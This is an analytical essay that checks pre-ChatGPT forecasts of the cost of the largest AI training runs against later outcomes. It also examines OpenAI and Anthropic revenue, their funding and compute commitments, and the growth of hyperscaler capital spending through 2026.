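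Credit matters too. Governments can usually borrow more cheaply than companies, but they repay the debt for a Moon landing from taxes. A company can offer lenders the data center itself and the rent that customers have agreed to pay for it, so each new building with a paying customer can support more borrowing. Cotra had allowed for large loans, but she tied them to one company's attempt to build transformative AI and limited them to that company's market value. She didn't consider that several companies might raise money at the same time for machines that serve the whole economy.

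### The cost of a single run

None of this has produced a training run on the scale of a megaproject. The most expensive run on Poleg's chart cost roughly $400 million, or about 0.001 percent of US GDP. That is slightly less than Lohn and Musser's trend line projected for the end of 2021.

A single training run would cost far less than the Apollo-sized program behind it. In Berg and Ho's scenario, the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, and four-fifths of the total buys $586 billion of hardware. A 100-day run would use up about 8 percent of the hardware's value, or $50 billion, which is less than 0.2 percent of GDP. Berg and Ho estimate that the run would use 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 200 times the compute of Grok 4.

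A three-month training run that cost 1 percent of GDP, which Cotra's cap allows, would need about $4 trillion of machines. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could use a little over $15 billion worth. If the value of the machines available to OpenAI kept growing by its recent factor of 2.2 a year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expected that to take until about 2035, because larger clusters take longer to build.

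Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* uses Cotra's figure of 1 percent of US GDP, which was $233 billion in 2021, as a threshold for investment in AI. It starts from a training run that cost about $3 million and assumes that costs keep growing roughly threefold a year, as they had in the past. At that rate, the cost of one run would pass the threshold in 2032. Cottier and colleagues found slower growth of 2.4-fold a year, which would raise the cost of a run from $400 million in 2026 to 1 percent of current US GDP by about 2034.

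## What did forecasters expect just before ChatGPT, and what happened?

Carey, Cotra, and Lohn and Musser each built a forecast from their own assumptions. In 2022, a much larger group forecast how much the largest training run would cost by specific dates, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Half of the superforecasters in the group expected no run to cost more than $35 million by the end of 2024, but OpenAI had probably already spent more than that on GPT-4.

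The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to 31 October 2022. The participants were 80 *superforecasters* (people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on AI or other threats to humanity's survival. They worked in teams, argued in writing, and summarized their reasons for each forecast. The institute designed the process to reward both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023).

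In Question 46, forecasters predicted how much developers would spend on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Each forecaster gave a median and several other percentiles, including the 5th and 95th. The 95th percentile is the figure that the forecaster thinks has a 1 in 20 chance of being too low.

### The tournament's forecasts

For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million, with a typical 5th percentile of $10 million and a typical 95th of $70 million. The experts' median was $60 million, but only 14 to 21 experts answered the questions on AI inputs, compared with 31 or 32 superforecasters, and at most seven of those experts specialized in AI.

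For 2030, the median was about $100 million and the 95th percentile was $250 million. Both figures come from a comment under Rose Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. The commenter first gave lower numbers, then accepted a correction from Josh Rosenberg, one of the tournament's organizers.

The superforecasters' figures for 2050 follow from the doubling time of 8.4 years that Hadshar calculated for the whole period from 2024. At that rate, $35 million in 2024 grows to about $300 million by 2050. The same method puts the 95th percentile for 2050 at about $1 billion, the sum Cotra had expected for 2025.

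Hadshar calculates that the forecasts imply spending growth of 6.4 to 11 percent a year for superforecasters and 5.7 to 19.5 percent for experts. She obtained each range by connecting the low forecast for 2024 to the low forecast for 2050, and the high forecast for 2024 to the high forecast for 2050. This could understate the growth superforecasters thought possible, since spending might start low and end high. But even a rise from $10 million in 2024 to $1 billion in 2050 is only 19 percent a year.

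The superforecasters also expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. Together, the two forecasts imply that the compute used in the largest training run would double about every 2.8 years. That is slower than Moore's law and the pace at which Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla expected growth to settle after their projected slowdown. Unlike Carey's forecast, this one predicted a stall in the level of spending as well as its growth.

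When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, the median date for the arrival of transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The forecast of slower growth in spending contributed more to this delay than any other input the tournament covered.

### Reasons for low forecasts

The teams disagreed mainly about where to start their estimates. Some forecasters took the current cost of a large training run and applied what one team called "a modest multiplier". Others followed Cotra and expected costs to rise quickly toward a limit set by company budgets or past megaprojects. The medians mostly reflected the first approach.

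The best evidence for a stall was that training costs had apparently stopped rising. One team wrote that they had stayed around $10 million for several years, and that PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, cost about as much to train as AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 game-playing program. Another team calculated that if the earlier trend had continued, a training run would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million.

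These teams were right that the record had stayed flat, which Lohn and Musser had missed earlier the same year, but a flat record is weak evidence that costs will stay flat. DeepMind's game programs had been far larger than anything else of their time, so for several years other models could grow very quickly without setting a new record. GPT-3, for example, used about 40,000 times as much compute as the first transformer had three years earlier. By 2022 language models had caught up with the game programs, so any further growth would raise the record.

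One team cited Carey's post as evidence of a limit, reasoning that a training run that followed the trend would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the budget of even the biggest companies. This is a good reason to expect tenfold yearly growth to end, but not to expect costs to stay near $10 million. Carey had allowed that a private company could spend $20 billion on one run, almost 600 times the superforecasters' median for 2024, so a forecaster could have accepted everything he wrote and still predicted a billion-dollar run.

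The economic downturn was another reason for caution. Technology companies' share prices had fallen. One team pointed to "serious belt-tightening" at Meta and Google and thought the days of easy money might be over. In August 2022, Cotra wrote that the downturn had made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seem less likely to her, but only a little. Several months of cost-cutting are weak evidence about spending in 2030 or 2050.

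Several teams expected developers to need less compute. They thought chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve, and developers could build on models they had already trained. One team thought these savings might reduce the cost of the largest run after 2030. The argument assumes that developers want a model of a certain quality and will keep any savings. But developers who want the best model they can afford will spend the savings on a larger run, as developers had done since 2012.

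Data seemed to be a further obstacle. Earlier in 2022, DeepMind had reported that its language model Chinchilla outperformed larger ones because it was trained on more text. One team inferred that developers would run short of text, build smaller models and use less compute, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. But DeepMind's finding concerned how to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and data. It didn't show that more compute had stopped helping. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3.

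Some forecasters doubted that the spending made commercial sense. One team summarized their view as the possibility that the recent spending was "just researchers showing off" and that companies would soon cut back. Others pointed out that nobody wants a training run to last more than a few months, so the size of a data center might limit how much a developer could spend on a single run.

One team gave a reason for a low forecast that has held up fairly well. They suggested that total spending on training might increase a good deal while each experiment stayed small, because developers would assemble AI systems from separately trained parts. They were wrong about the mechanism, since the largest runs kept growing. But they had distinguished the cost of a single run from total spending, and most of the money did later go to things other than the largest runs.

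### Reasons for high forecasts, and the effect of discussion

The forecasters who expected higher costs gave reasons much closer to what happened. One team wrote that companies were only beginning to make money from AI, and that developers would pay for more complex projects as AI created more value. Another pointed to "strong competition between players with deep pockets" who had every incentive to develop and sell AI products. These forecasters also raised more dramatic possibilities, such as an international research project, a race between the United States and China, or economic growth so fast that spending would have no practical limit.

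Forecasters in the tournament raised the right arguments but gave them little weight. The team that mentioned competition also mentioned tighter budgets. The team that expected AI to create value had a median forecast of only $25 million for 2024, and offered that argument as a reason someone might forecast higher.

Discussion made the experts' forecasts of the cost of training runs worse. The experts started well above the superforecasters but lowered their forecasts during the tournament, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. The experts gave way to people who knew less about AI and whose forecasts were less accurate. This was unusual, because on existential threats, the tournament's main subject, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument didn't change either group's views much.

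### What the largest runs cost

Nobody publishes a complete record of what training runs cost, and estimates for the same run can differ several times over because they measure different things. These are the estimates for the most expensive known runs, along with a few cheaper ones that show how flat costs were before GPT-4:

| Training run | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | $10 million | Share of hardware and electricity, with preliminary experiments |
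| AlphaStar, 2019 | About $1 million | Rental price |
| GPT-3, 2020 | $4.6 million | Rental price |
| PaLM, 2022 | Around $10 million | Rough figure from a tournament team |
| GPT-4, 2022 | $40 million | Run cost |
| GPT-4, 2022 | $109 million | Rental price |
| Metaculus' first settled year, probably 2023 | $178 million | Probably rental price |
| Most expensive run on Poleg's chart, July 2026 | About $400 million | Probably run cost |

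AlphaStar was DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Cotra remarked that a run two to eight times as large would cost $2 million to $8 million, which implies that AlphaStar cost about $1 million.

Cottier and colleagues made the most systematic estimates of run costs, which include chips, servers, network equipment and electricity. They found that these costs grew 2.4-fold a year, and Cottier's earlier analysis, which Hadshar cites, found roughly threefold yearly growth. Both rates are far above the 6 to 20 percent a year that the tournament's forecasts implied.

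The rental price of compute is higher than what a large developer pays, because it includes the cloud provider's profit and the cost of idle machines. Cotra thought that big companies got compute two to three times cheaper than the public rate. The two figures for GPT-4 differ by about the same factor. The gap between rental prices and developers' costs may also explain why the forecasting platform Metaculus settled its question *Most expensive AI training run by year* at $178 million.

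Since GPT-4, training costs have grown a little more slowly than Cottier and colleagues' rate of 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 around August 2022. Costs rose 2.2-fold a year from then if the $400 million run on Poleg's chart took place in mid-2025, or 1.8-fold if it took place in mid-2026. At 2.4-fold a year, GPT-4's $40 million would have grown to a billion dollars by the spring of 2026, but no one has published an estimate that high for a training run. However, a developer may have spent more on a run that outsiders have been unable to estimate.

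According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, companies' total compute budgets have grown faster than the cost of their largest training runs, quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI.

### How far off the tournament was

There is no firm figure for the end of 2024, the date in the tournament's question. Assuming steady growth between GPT-4 and the $400 million run, the estimate is $160 million to $260 million. By that estimate, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of about five to seven, and the experts' by a factor of about three to four. The superforecasters' 95th percentile, $70 million, was less than half the low end of the range.

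GPT-4 alone shows that the superforecasters' median of $35 million was too low. Epoch AI estimated at the time that OpenAI had spent $50 million on it by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. The later estimate of $40 million is still above the median. The forecasters' starting point of $4.6 million for GPT-3 was a rental price, and by that measure GPT-4 cost $109 million, three times the median and well above the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

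The forecasters could not have known this, because OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4 until March 2023. But the question covered unreleased models, so they could have allowed for the possibility that the largest run was still secret. Cotra did so in 2020, when she guessed that the most expensive unreleased run was two to eight times as large as AlphaStar. If the superforecasters were thinking only of published models, applying Cotra's multiplier to their median would give $70 million to $280 million, a range that includes the probable outcome. Hadshar found little sign that they had considered secret runs, and couldn't tell whether they disagreed with Cotra, overlooked the possibility or misunderstood the question.

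In the comments on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, one reader defended the forecasts as low but "not ridiculous" for people writing before ChatGPT and before Microsoft's largest investments in OpenAI. Another replied that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as compute. That $500 million is twice the tournament's 95th percentile of $250 million for a training run in 2030. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since $500 million of compute pays for several years of research, not one run. But Microsoft was willing to commit that much to a single AI developer before GPT-3 existed, so a 1 in 20 chance of a run above $250 million eleven years later looks much too small.

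The longer-range forecasts have fared worse. The most expensive run on Poleg's chart already costs four times the median forecast for 2030 and more than the implied median for 2050. Because the question asked for the largest experiment *by* 2030, a later fall in costs could not make that forecast correct. If costs keep growing at the lower rate of 1.8-fold a year, the largest run will cost between $5 billion and $6 billion at the end of 2030, more than 50 times the median for that year.

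Epoch AI's projections imply a similar sum. *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. This is the cost of buying the hardware. If a training run costs 5 percent of the price of its hardware, as GPT-4's did, every $100 billion of investment corresponds to a run costing about $5 billion.

The tournament's participants forecast too little spending. They also underestimated AI's results on several tests of ability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

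### Cotra's billion-dollar run

Cotra made her forecast two years before the tournament and came closer. She expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, preceded by one of at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one of at least $80 million by the end of 2021. No known run reached either of the earlier figures on time. GPT-3 cost about a quarter of the 2020 figure, and PaLM, which came out a few months after the end of 2021, cost about an eighth of the 2021 figure. Her forecast would have looked poor in the summer of 2022, which may be one reason so few people in the tournament followed it.

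GPT-4 then closed much of the gap. Growth rates since GPT-4 imply that the most expensive training run of 2025 cost $300 million to $400 million. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was in 2020 dollars, or about $1.25 billion in 2025 dollars, so it was too high by a factor of three or four. Her conservative forecast of $300 million was close to that estimate.

Her reasoning also holds up better than the tournament's. She thought enthusiasm for deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was already strong enough for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that brought in little revenue. The amount was about right, but she did not foresee how soon the revenue would come. The largest training runs of 2025 were no longer experiments with little revenue.

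Hadshar reached a similar conclusion in 2023, well before the outcome was clear. Although she had been working with the institute that ran the tournament, she judged its forecasters "much too conservative" and Cotra only a bit too aggressive. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, she guessed $650 million for 2025, "somewhat arbitrarily" choosing the midpoint between Cotra's conservative and main forecasts. Her guess was also too high.

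John Crox assessed Cotra's forecast even more favorably in a 2025 review, which Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described in 2026. Crox found that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who had later built a similar model, were both close on willingness to spend. An error of three or four times would be large in a company's budget, but "close" is a fair description for a five-year forecast of a quantity that grew roughly a hundredfold. The superforecasters made a larger error over little more than two years.

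But Crox's verdict applies to the cost of a training run, not to total AI spending. Cotra's model didn't require a forecast of how much hyperscalers would spend on data centers.

The table below compares the main forecasts made before ChatGPT with the outcomes. Outcomes in dollars are run costs, as far as the estimates allow, and cover only runs with published estimates.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
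|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | July 2018 | Latest date for companies to leave the 2012–2018 compute trend | Spring 2022 to early 2023 | Around 2018 |
| Carey | July 2018 | Most a company would pay for one run | $20 billion | About $400 million by July 2026 |
| Pesenti | 2019 | Cost of a top experiment | Below $100 million | About $400 million by July 2026 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Largest run by the end of 2021 | At least $80 million | About $10 million |
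| Cotra | 2020 | Largest run by 2025 | $1 billion | $300 million to $400 million |
| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | End of the 2012–2018 compute trend | Within two or three years, if not already | Around 2018 |
| Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla | 2022 | Compute of the largest run of 2025 | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | Largest run by the end of 2024 | $35 million | $160 million to $260 million |
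| Tournament experts | October 2022 | Largest run by the end of 2024 | $60 million | $160 million to $260 million |
| Tournament median | October 2022 | Largest run by the end of 2030 | $100 million | Already about $400 million |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | Largest run by the end of 2050 | About $300 million (implied) | Already about $400 million |

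## How much money did ChatGPT and its rivals bring in?

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. None of the forecasts made before ChatGPT included revenue from AI products. Their spending limits were based on research budgets, megaprojects, and companies' cash and credit.

### What a revenue term changes

A company that sells AI can spend part of its sales on more compute. It can also raise money from people who expect those sales to grow:

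yearly compute budget = share of sales spent on compute × sales + new capital

New capital depends largely on expected sales, so both parts of the budget can rise as the business grows. In a stall forecast, the ceiling then stops being a fixed sum and rises every year:

years left = log(ceiling ÷ present cost) ÷ (log(yearly growth factor of cost) − log(yearly growth factor of ceiling))

If the cost of a training run starts at Carey's $10 million and grows sevenfold a year, it reaches his $20 billion ceiling in 3.9 years, and the trend ends. If the ceiling also triples every year, roughly as fast as OpenAI's sales have grown since 2024, the trend lasts nine years. But the last training run would then cost about $380 trillion, twelve times the GDP of the United States, so no plausible revenue could have kept compute on the 2012–2018 trend.

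The result is different at the slower pace that followed. The cost of the largest training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year or less since 2016, so it falls further below a ceiling that triples every year. Revenue therefore matters little to the claim that the old growth rate would end, but it matters a great deal to any assumption about how much companies would spend.

### From a free chatbot to business customers

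OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a million users within five days and 100 million weekly users a year later. By August 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Google's rival app, Gemini, passed a billion monthly users that month.

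Most of these people pay nothing. OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023, and for the next two years consumers were its main source of income. Fortune (2024), citing documents seen by the New York Times, reported that in September 2024 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to bring in $2.7 billion of that year's $3.7 billion in revenue. About 11 million people paying $20 a month all year would produce $2.7 billion. OpenAI has since begun testing advertisements in the free version and in Go, a cheaper subscription.

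Developers instead pay for each token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word, that their programs send to a model or receive from it. For Sonnet 5.5, its mid-priced model, Anthropic charges $2 for every million tokens a program sends and $10 for every million it receives. A coding agent uses far more tokens than an ordinary chat because it reads a project's files, edits them, runs tests and checks the results. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in April. Products like these can multiply revenue even if the number of users stays the same.

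Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and usage-based charges made up 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The number of customers spending more than $100,000 annually rose from 950 to 11,900 in a year, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found in the company's securities filing that its net revenue retention was about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much.

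OpenAI's sales moved the same way. Business customers supplied more than half of its revenue for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, according to Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. According to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), sales to businesses doubled from the previous quarter, while total revenue rose by nearly half. These figures imply that businesses accounted for about three-quarters of the growth and that consumer sales rose by roughly a fifth.

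Consumers probably now supply less than a third of the two companies' combined revenue, even counting all of Anthropic's subscriptions as consumer sales. The forecasters foresaw neither the consumer product that became popular very quickly nor the much larger business market that followed.

### Revenue by year

Anthropic's figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the filing for its November 2026 stock-market listing. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. The last column of the table gives *annualized run rates*, which are usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve and are not revenue for any year.

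| Period | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue | Annualized run rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28 million | – | – |
| 2023 | About $0.8 billion (estimate) | – | OpenAI $1.6 billion (December); Anthropic $87 million (January 2024) |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion (expected in September) | About $0.4 billion | OpenAI $3.6 billion (August); Anthropic $1 billion (December) |
| 2025 | $12 billion to $14 billion (estimate) | $4.6 billion | Anthropic $9 billion (end of year) |
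| January–September 2026 | About $17 billion from April to September | $33.2 billion | OpenAI $50 billion (November); Anthropic $80 billion (October, Sacra's estimate) |

OpenAI took in about $0.8 billion in 2023, estimated by drawing straight lines between monthly revenue figures. Revenue was about $17 million a month at the start of the year and, according to Fortune (2023), about $80 million a month by August. Techzine's *OpenAI reaches €1.45 billion annual revenue* gives $1.6 billion for the whole year, but that would have required an average of $133 million a month, so the figure must be the annual run rate in December.

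OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times what it had been a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That implies revenue of about $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which suggests $12 billion to $14 billion for that year.

Run rates can make a fast-growing company look much larger than its accounts do. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, but its revenue for the year was half that. Run rates also depend on how a company counts its sales. Blake reports that OpenAI's run rate was revised from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting.

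### What OpenAI expected in late 2022

OpenAI expected to grow quickly but underestimated how large its sales would become. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022), in *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024*, described the company's recent pitch to investors. Three people briefed on the pitch said OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, according to Rappler's copy of the story.

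Revenue was about four times the projection in both years. Techzine makes the 2023 error look twice as large by comparing a full-year projection with December's run rate.

Nearly all of the error in OpenAI's projection arose in the first year. The company projected that revenue would grow fivefold from 2023 to 2024, and it grew between four- and fivefold. OpenAI may have prepared the pitch before ChatGPT's release, in which case it did not foresee the sudden arrival of users but predicted the growth that followed quite well.

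Companies have reason to be optimistic when they ask investors for money, so if OpenAI's pitch was too low by a factor of four, few outsiders probably expected more. Even this projection would have helped the tournament's forecasters, but they had finished six weeks before the story appeared. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run was $35 million, only 3.5 percent of the revenue OpenAI expected for 2024.

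OpenAI's later projections were more accurate. In September 2024 it expected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025, slightly less than it probably earned. By late 2026 it was overestimating. Its annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, and its results for the quarter were nearly 20 percent below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

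### How sales pay for compute

A developer must first pay for the inference that answers its customers. It can spend whatever remains on training, research and salaries. Anthropic compares its revenue with everything it spends on compute and infrastructure, including training:

| Quarter | Revenue, billions of dollars | Compute and infrastructure, billions of dollars | Revenue per dollar of compute |
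|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.0 | 2.9 | $0.69 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 |

At the end of 2025, the company's sales didn't cover its compute bill, so investors had to pay for the rest of the compute and all of its other costs. Two quarters later, sales were twice the compute bill, and customers were paying for the training of new models as well as their own use of existing ones.

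Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell in the third quarter of 2026. The company had bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, which it said costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million.

Little of this money went directly into buying machines. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash, while its capital expenditure was $0.5 billion. It rented most of its compute, so its customers' payments reached data center builders mainly as rent.

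### How expected sales pay for compute

A developer can also sell shares to investors who expect its revenue to grow. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Your AI Reference (2026) puts its annual run rate at $47 billion, so the valuation was about 20 times yearly sales. By selling less than 7 percent of the company, Anthropic raised as much as it would have earned from about 17 months of sales at that rate. At that ratio, each additional dollar of yearly sales adds about $20 to the company's value, so rising sales increase what it can raise much faster than what it earns.

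In late 2022, OpenAI issued shares at a valuation of $20 billion, at least 500 times its revenue, according to The Decoder. Its revenue that year was $28 million, which puts the multiple at about 700. In November 2026, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its revenue run rate. Investors were still counting on years of growth, but they could now base their expectations on a large existing business.

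Unspent money can also help a developer obtain compute, because suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a customer that has large reserves. Most of the $126.8 billion that PitchBook (2026) described Anthropic as having "deployed" was still in the bank. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, a difference of $10 billion. Sacra counts only about $125 billion raised, so the amount used was probably no more than that $10 billion.

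Lenders can finance an AI company's chips by lending to its supplier. Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic has about $161 billion of equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom, and that Broadcom has sought $60 billion in debt to fund the chips. Broadcom's lenders are therefore relying partly on Anthropic's future sales.

The two sources of money are not fully independent. Google invests in Anthropic and sells it cloud computing, and Anthropic has committed to buying at least $121 billion of it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If one of these companies lost interest in AI, Anthropic could lose sales, investment and computing capacity at once.

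### How much sales paid for

Anthropic's accounts for 2025 show revenue of $4.6 billion and operating costs of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Revenue covered 36 percent of operating costs, leaving an operating loss of $8.06 billion. The company raised $13 billion in a single funding round that September, more than enough to cover the loss.

The company also reported a net loss of $42 billion for the year, but about $34 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that could later turn into shares, and the charge recorded the rise in their value as the company became more valuable. The charge used no cash, so the operating loss is the better measure of how far operating costs exceeded sales.

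Sales covered a larger share of spending when measured in cash. Shortly before the end of 2025, Anthropic was on course to use $2.8 billion more cash that year than it took in, according to Fortune (2025), which implies that customers supplied roughly 60 percent of the cash it spent. The two measures differ partly because a company can pay its staff in shares, which costs it no cash. But employees who accept shares are also counting on future sales, so the lower figure of 36 percent better reflects how much of the cost customers had paid for.

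The same calculation for other periods shows how differently the two companies have developed:

| Company and period | Revenue, billions of dollars | Operating loss, billions of dollars | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (expected in September) | 3.7 | 5.0 | 43% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 36% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | 33.2 | 1.3 | 96% |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 48% |

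The figure for OpenAI in 2024 is slightly too high, because the expected loss left out pay in shares.

In less than a year, Anthropic went from relying mostly on investors to paying nearly all of its costs from sales. OpenAI still needed about as much money from investors as from customers. Together, the two companies had costs of about $38 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue covered 70 percent of that, and investors covered the rest because they expected revenue to grow.

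Both companies raised far more than they needed to cover these losses. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference, and Anthropic raised $95 billion in two rounds by the end of May. Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion when it went public in November, the most any company has ever raised by going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Almost all of the shares sold were new, so nearly all of that money went to Anthropic.

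They need such reserves because they have promised to buy much more compute than they use now. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. At the third quarter's pace, that is slightly more than a year of sales, and the full $895 billion is about 13 years of sales.

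Customers, by contrast, had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future purchases from Anthropic, less than 2 percent of what it had promised its suppliers. Anthropic's future spending therefore depends almost entirely on sales that nobody has yet agreed to. This doesn't mean that demand is about to collapse, since many customers pay as they go. But sales growth did slow, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

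OpenAI depends on expected sales even for the current year. If its fourth-quarter revenue matches November's run rate, it will take in at most about $36 billion in 2026, but it has committed about $50 billion to compute alone.

Together, the two companies earned far too little to pay for the whole industry's construction. Their combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $108 billion at an annual rate. If all of it had gone to the hyperscalers, it would have covered only about a seventh of their 2026 capital expenditure, which Vanguard puts at $777 billion. The assets last for years, so one year of AI sales would not need to cover their full cost, but the hyperscalers still had to find most of the money elsewhere.

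## Why did the cloud companies decide to spend so much?

The hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose fivefold between 2023 and 2026. At first they mostly built ahead of demand, because they feared losing business to one another. By 2026 at least some of them also had more demand for computing power than they could meet. The spending limits in the stall forecasts didn't account for either reason.

### Capital expenditure by year

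Vanguard's yearly series covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. It includes everything they spend on long-lived assets, even offices and warehouses:

| Year | Capital expenditure, billions of dollars | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | – |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 (estimate) | 777 | +87% |

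The 2026 figure is financial analysts' consensus forecast as of the end of July, according to *The AI buildout comes to the bond market* (Kresnak and Baynes, 2026).

The companies' own plans are consistent with it. Charles Fitzgerald has reviewed this spending every year for a decade on his blog, Platformonomics. The table below combines the latest plans, from his *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), with past spending from three of his yearly reviews: *Follow the CAPEX* (2024), *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

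| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan, January | 2026 plan, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53.7 | 83.9 | 134.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.5 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41.2 | 75.6 | 118 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 155 | 251 | 416 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Oracle would add about $50 billion in 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, which brings the total for all five companies to $770–790 billion. The other four had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. To carry out their plans, they need to spend about as much in the fourth quarter as the record $210 billion they spent in the third.

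Fitzgerald's 2025 total for four companies matches Vanguard's for five only by coincidence. He leaves out Oracle but counts equipment acquired through finance leases, which Vanguard apparently leaves out. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* counts both Oracle and the leased equipment and finds nearly $500 billion.

### The share that goes to AI

None of the companies discloses how much of this money goes to AI, but one can estimate it by subtracting what they would have spent otherwise. If their 2022 spending of $159 billion had grown by 10 to 20 percent a year, it would have reached $233 billion to $330 billion in 2026. The remaining $447 billion to $544 billion, or 58 to 70 percent of Vanguard's figure, would be due to AI.

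The result depends on the assumed growth rate. From 2020 to 2022 spending grew by 28 percent a year, and at that pace AI's share would be only 45 percent. But Amazon was expanding its warehouses unusually fast in those years. The method also doesn't count AI machines that the companies bought in place of ordinary servers, so the true share is higher.

A reasonable estimate for AI spending in 2026 is about two-thirds of the total, or roughly $500 billion. The rest includes spending on Amazon's other businesses, since its cloud unit, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter. Axios's figure of nearly $700 billion for AI alone is therefore probably too high.

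AI's share was probably smaller a year earlier. According to MTN Consulting's *Webscale Market Tracker, 2Q25*, 25 large internet companies put 61 percent of their capital expenditure into technical infrastructure in the year to June 2025, and some of that was ordinary cloud equipment.

### The dip in 2023

In 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, the hyperscalers spent slightly less than in 2022. Amazon accounted for most of the cuts. It had doubled the size of its warehouse network during the pandemic, spending $73.7 billion in 2021, and finished just as shoppers were going back to stores. It then cut capital expenditure by 9 percent in 2022 and 20 percent in 2023.

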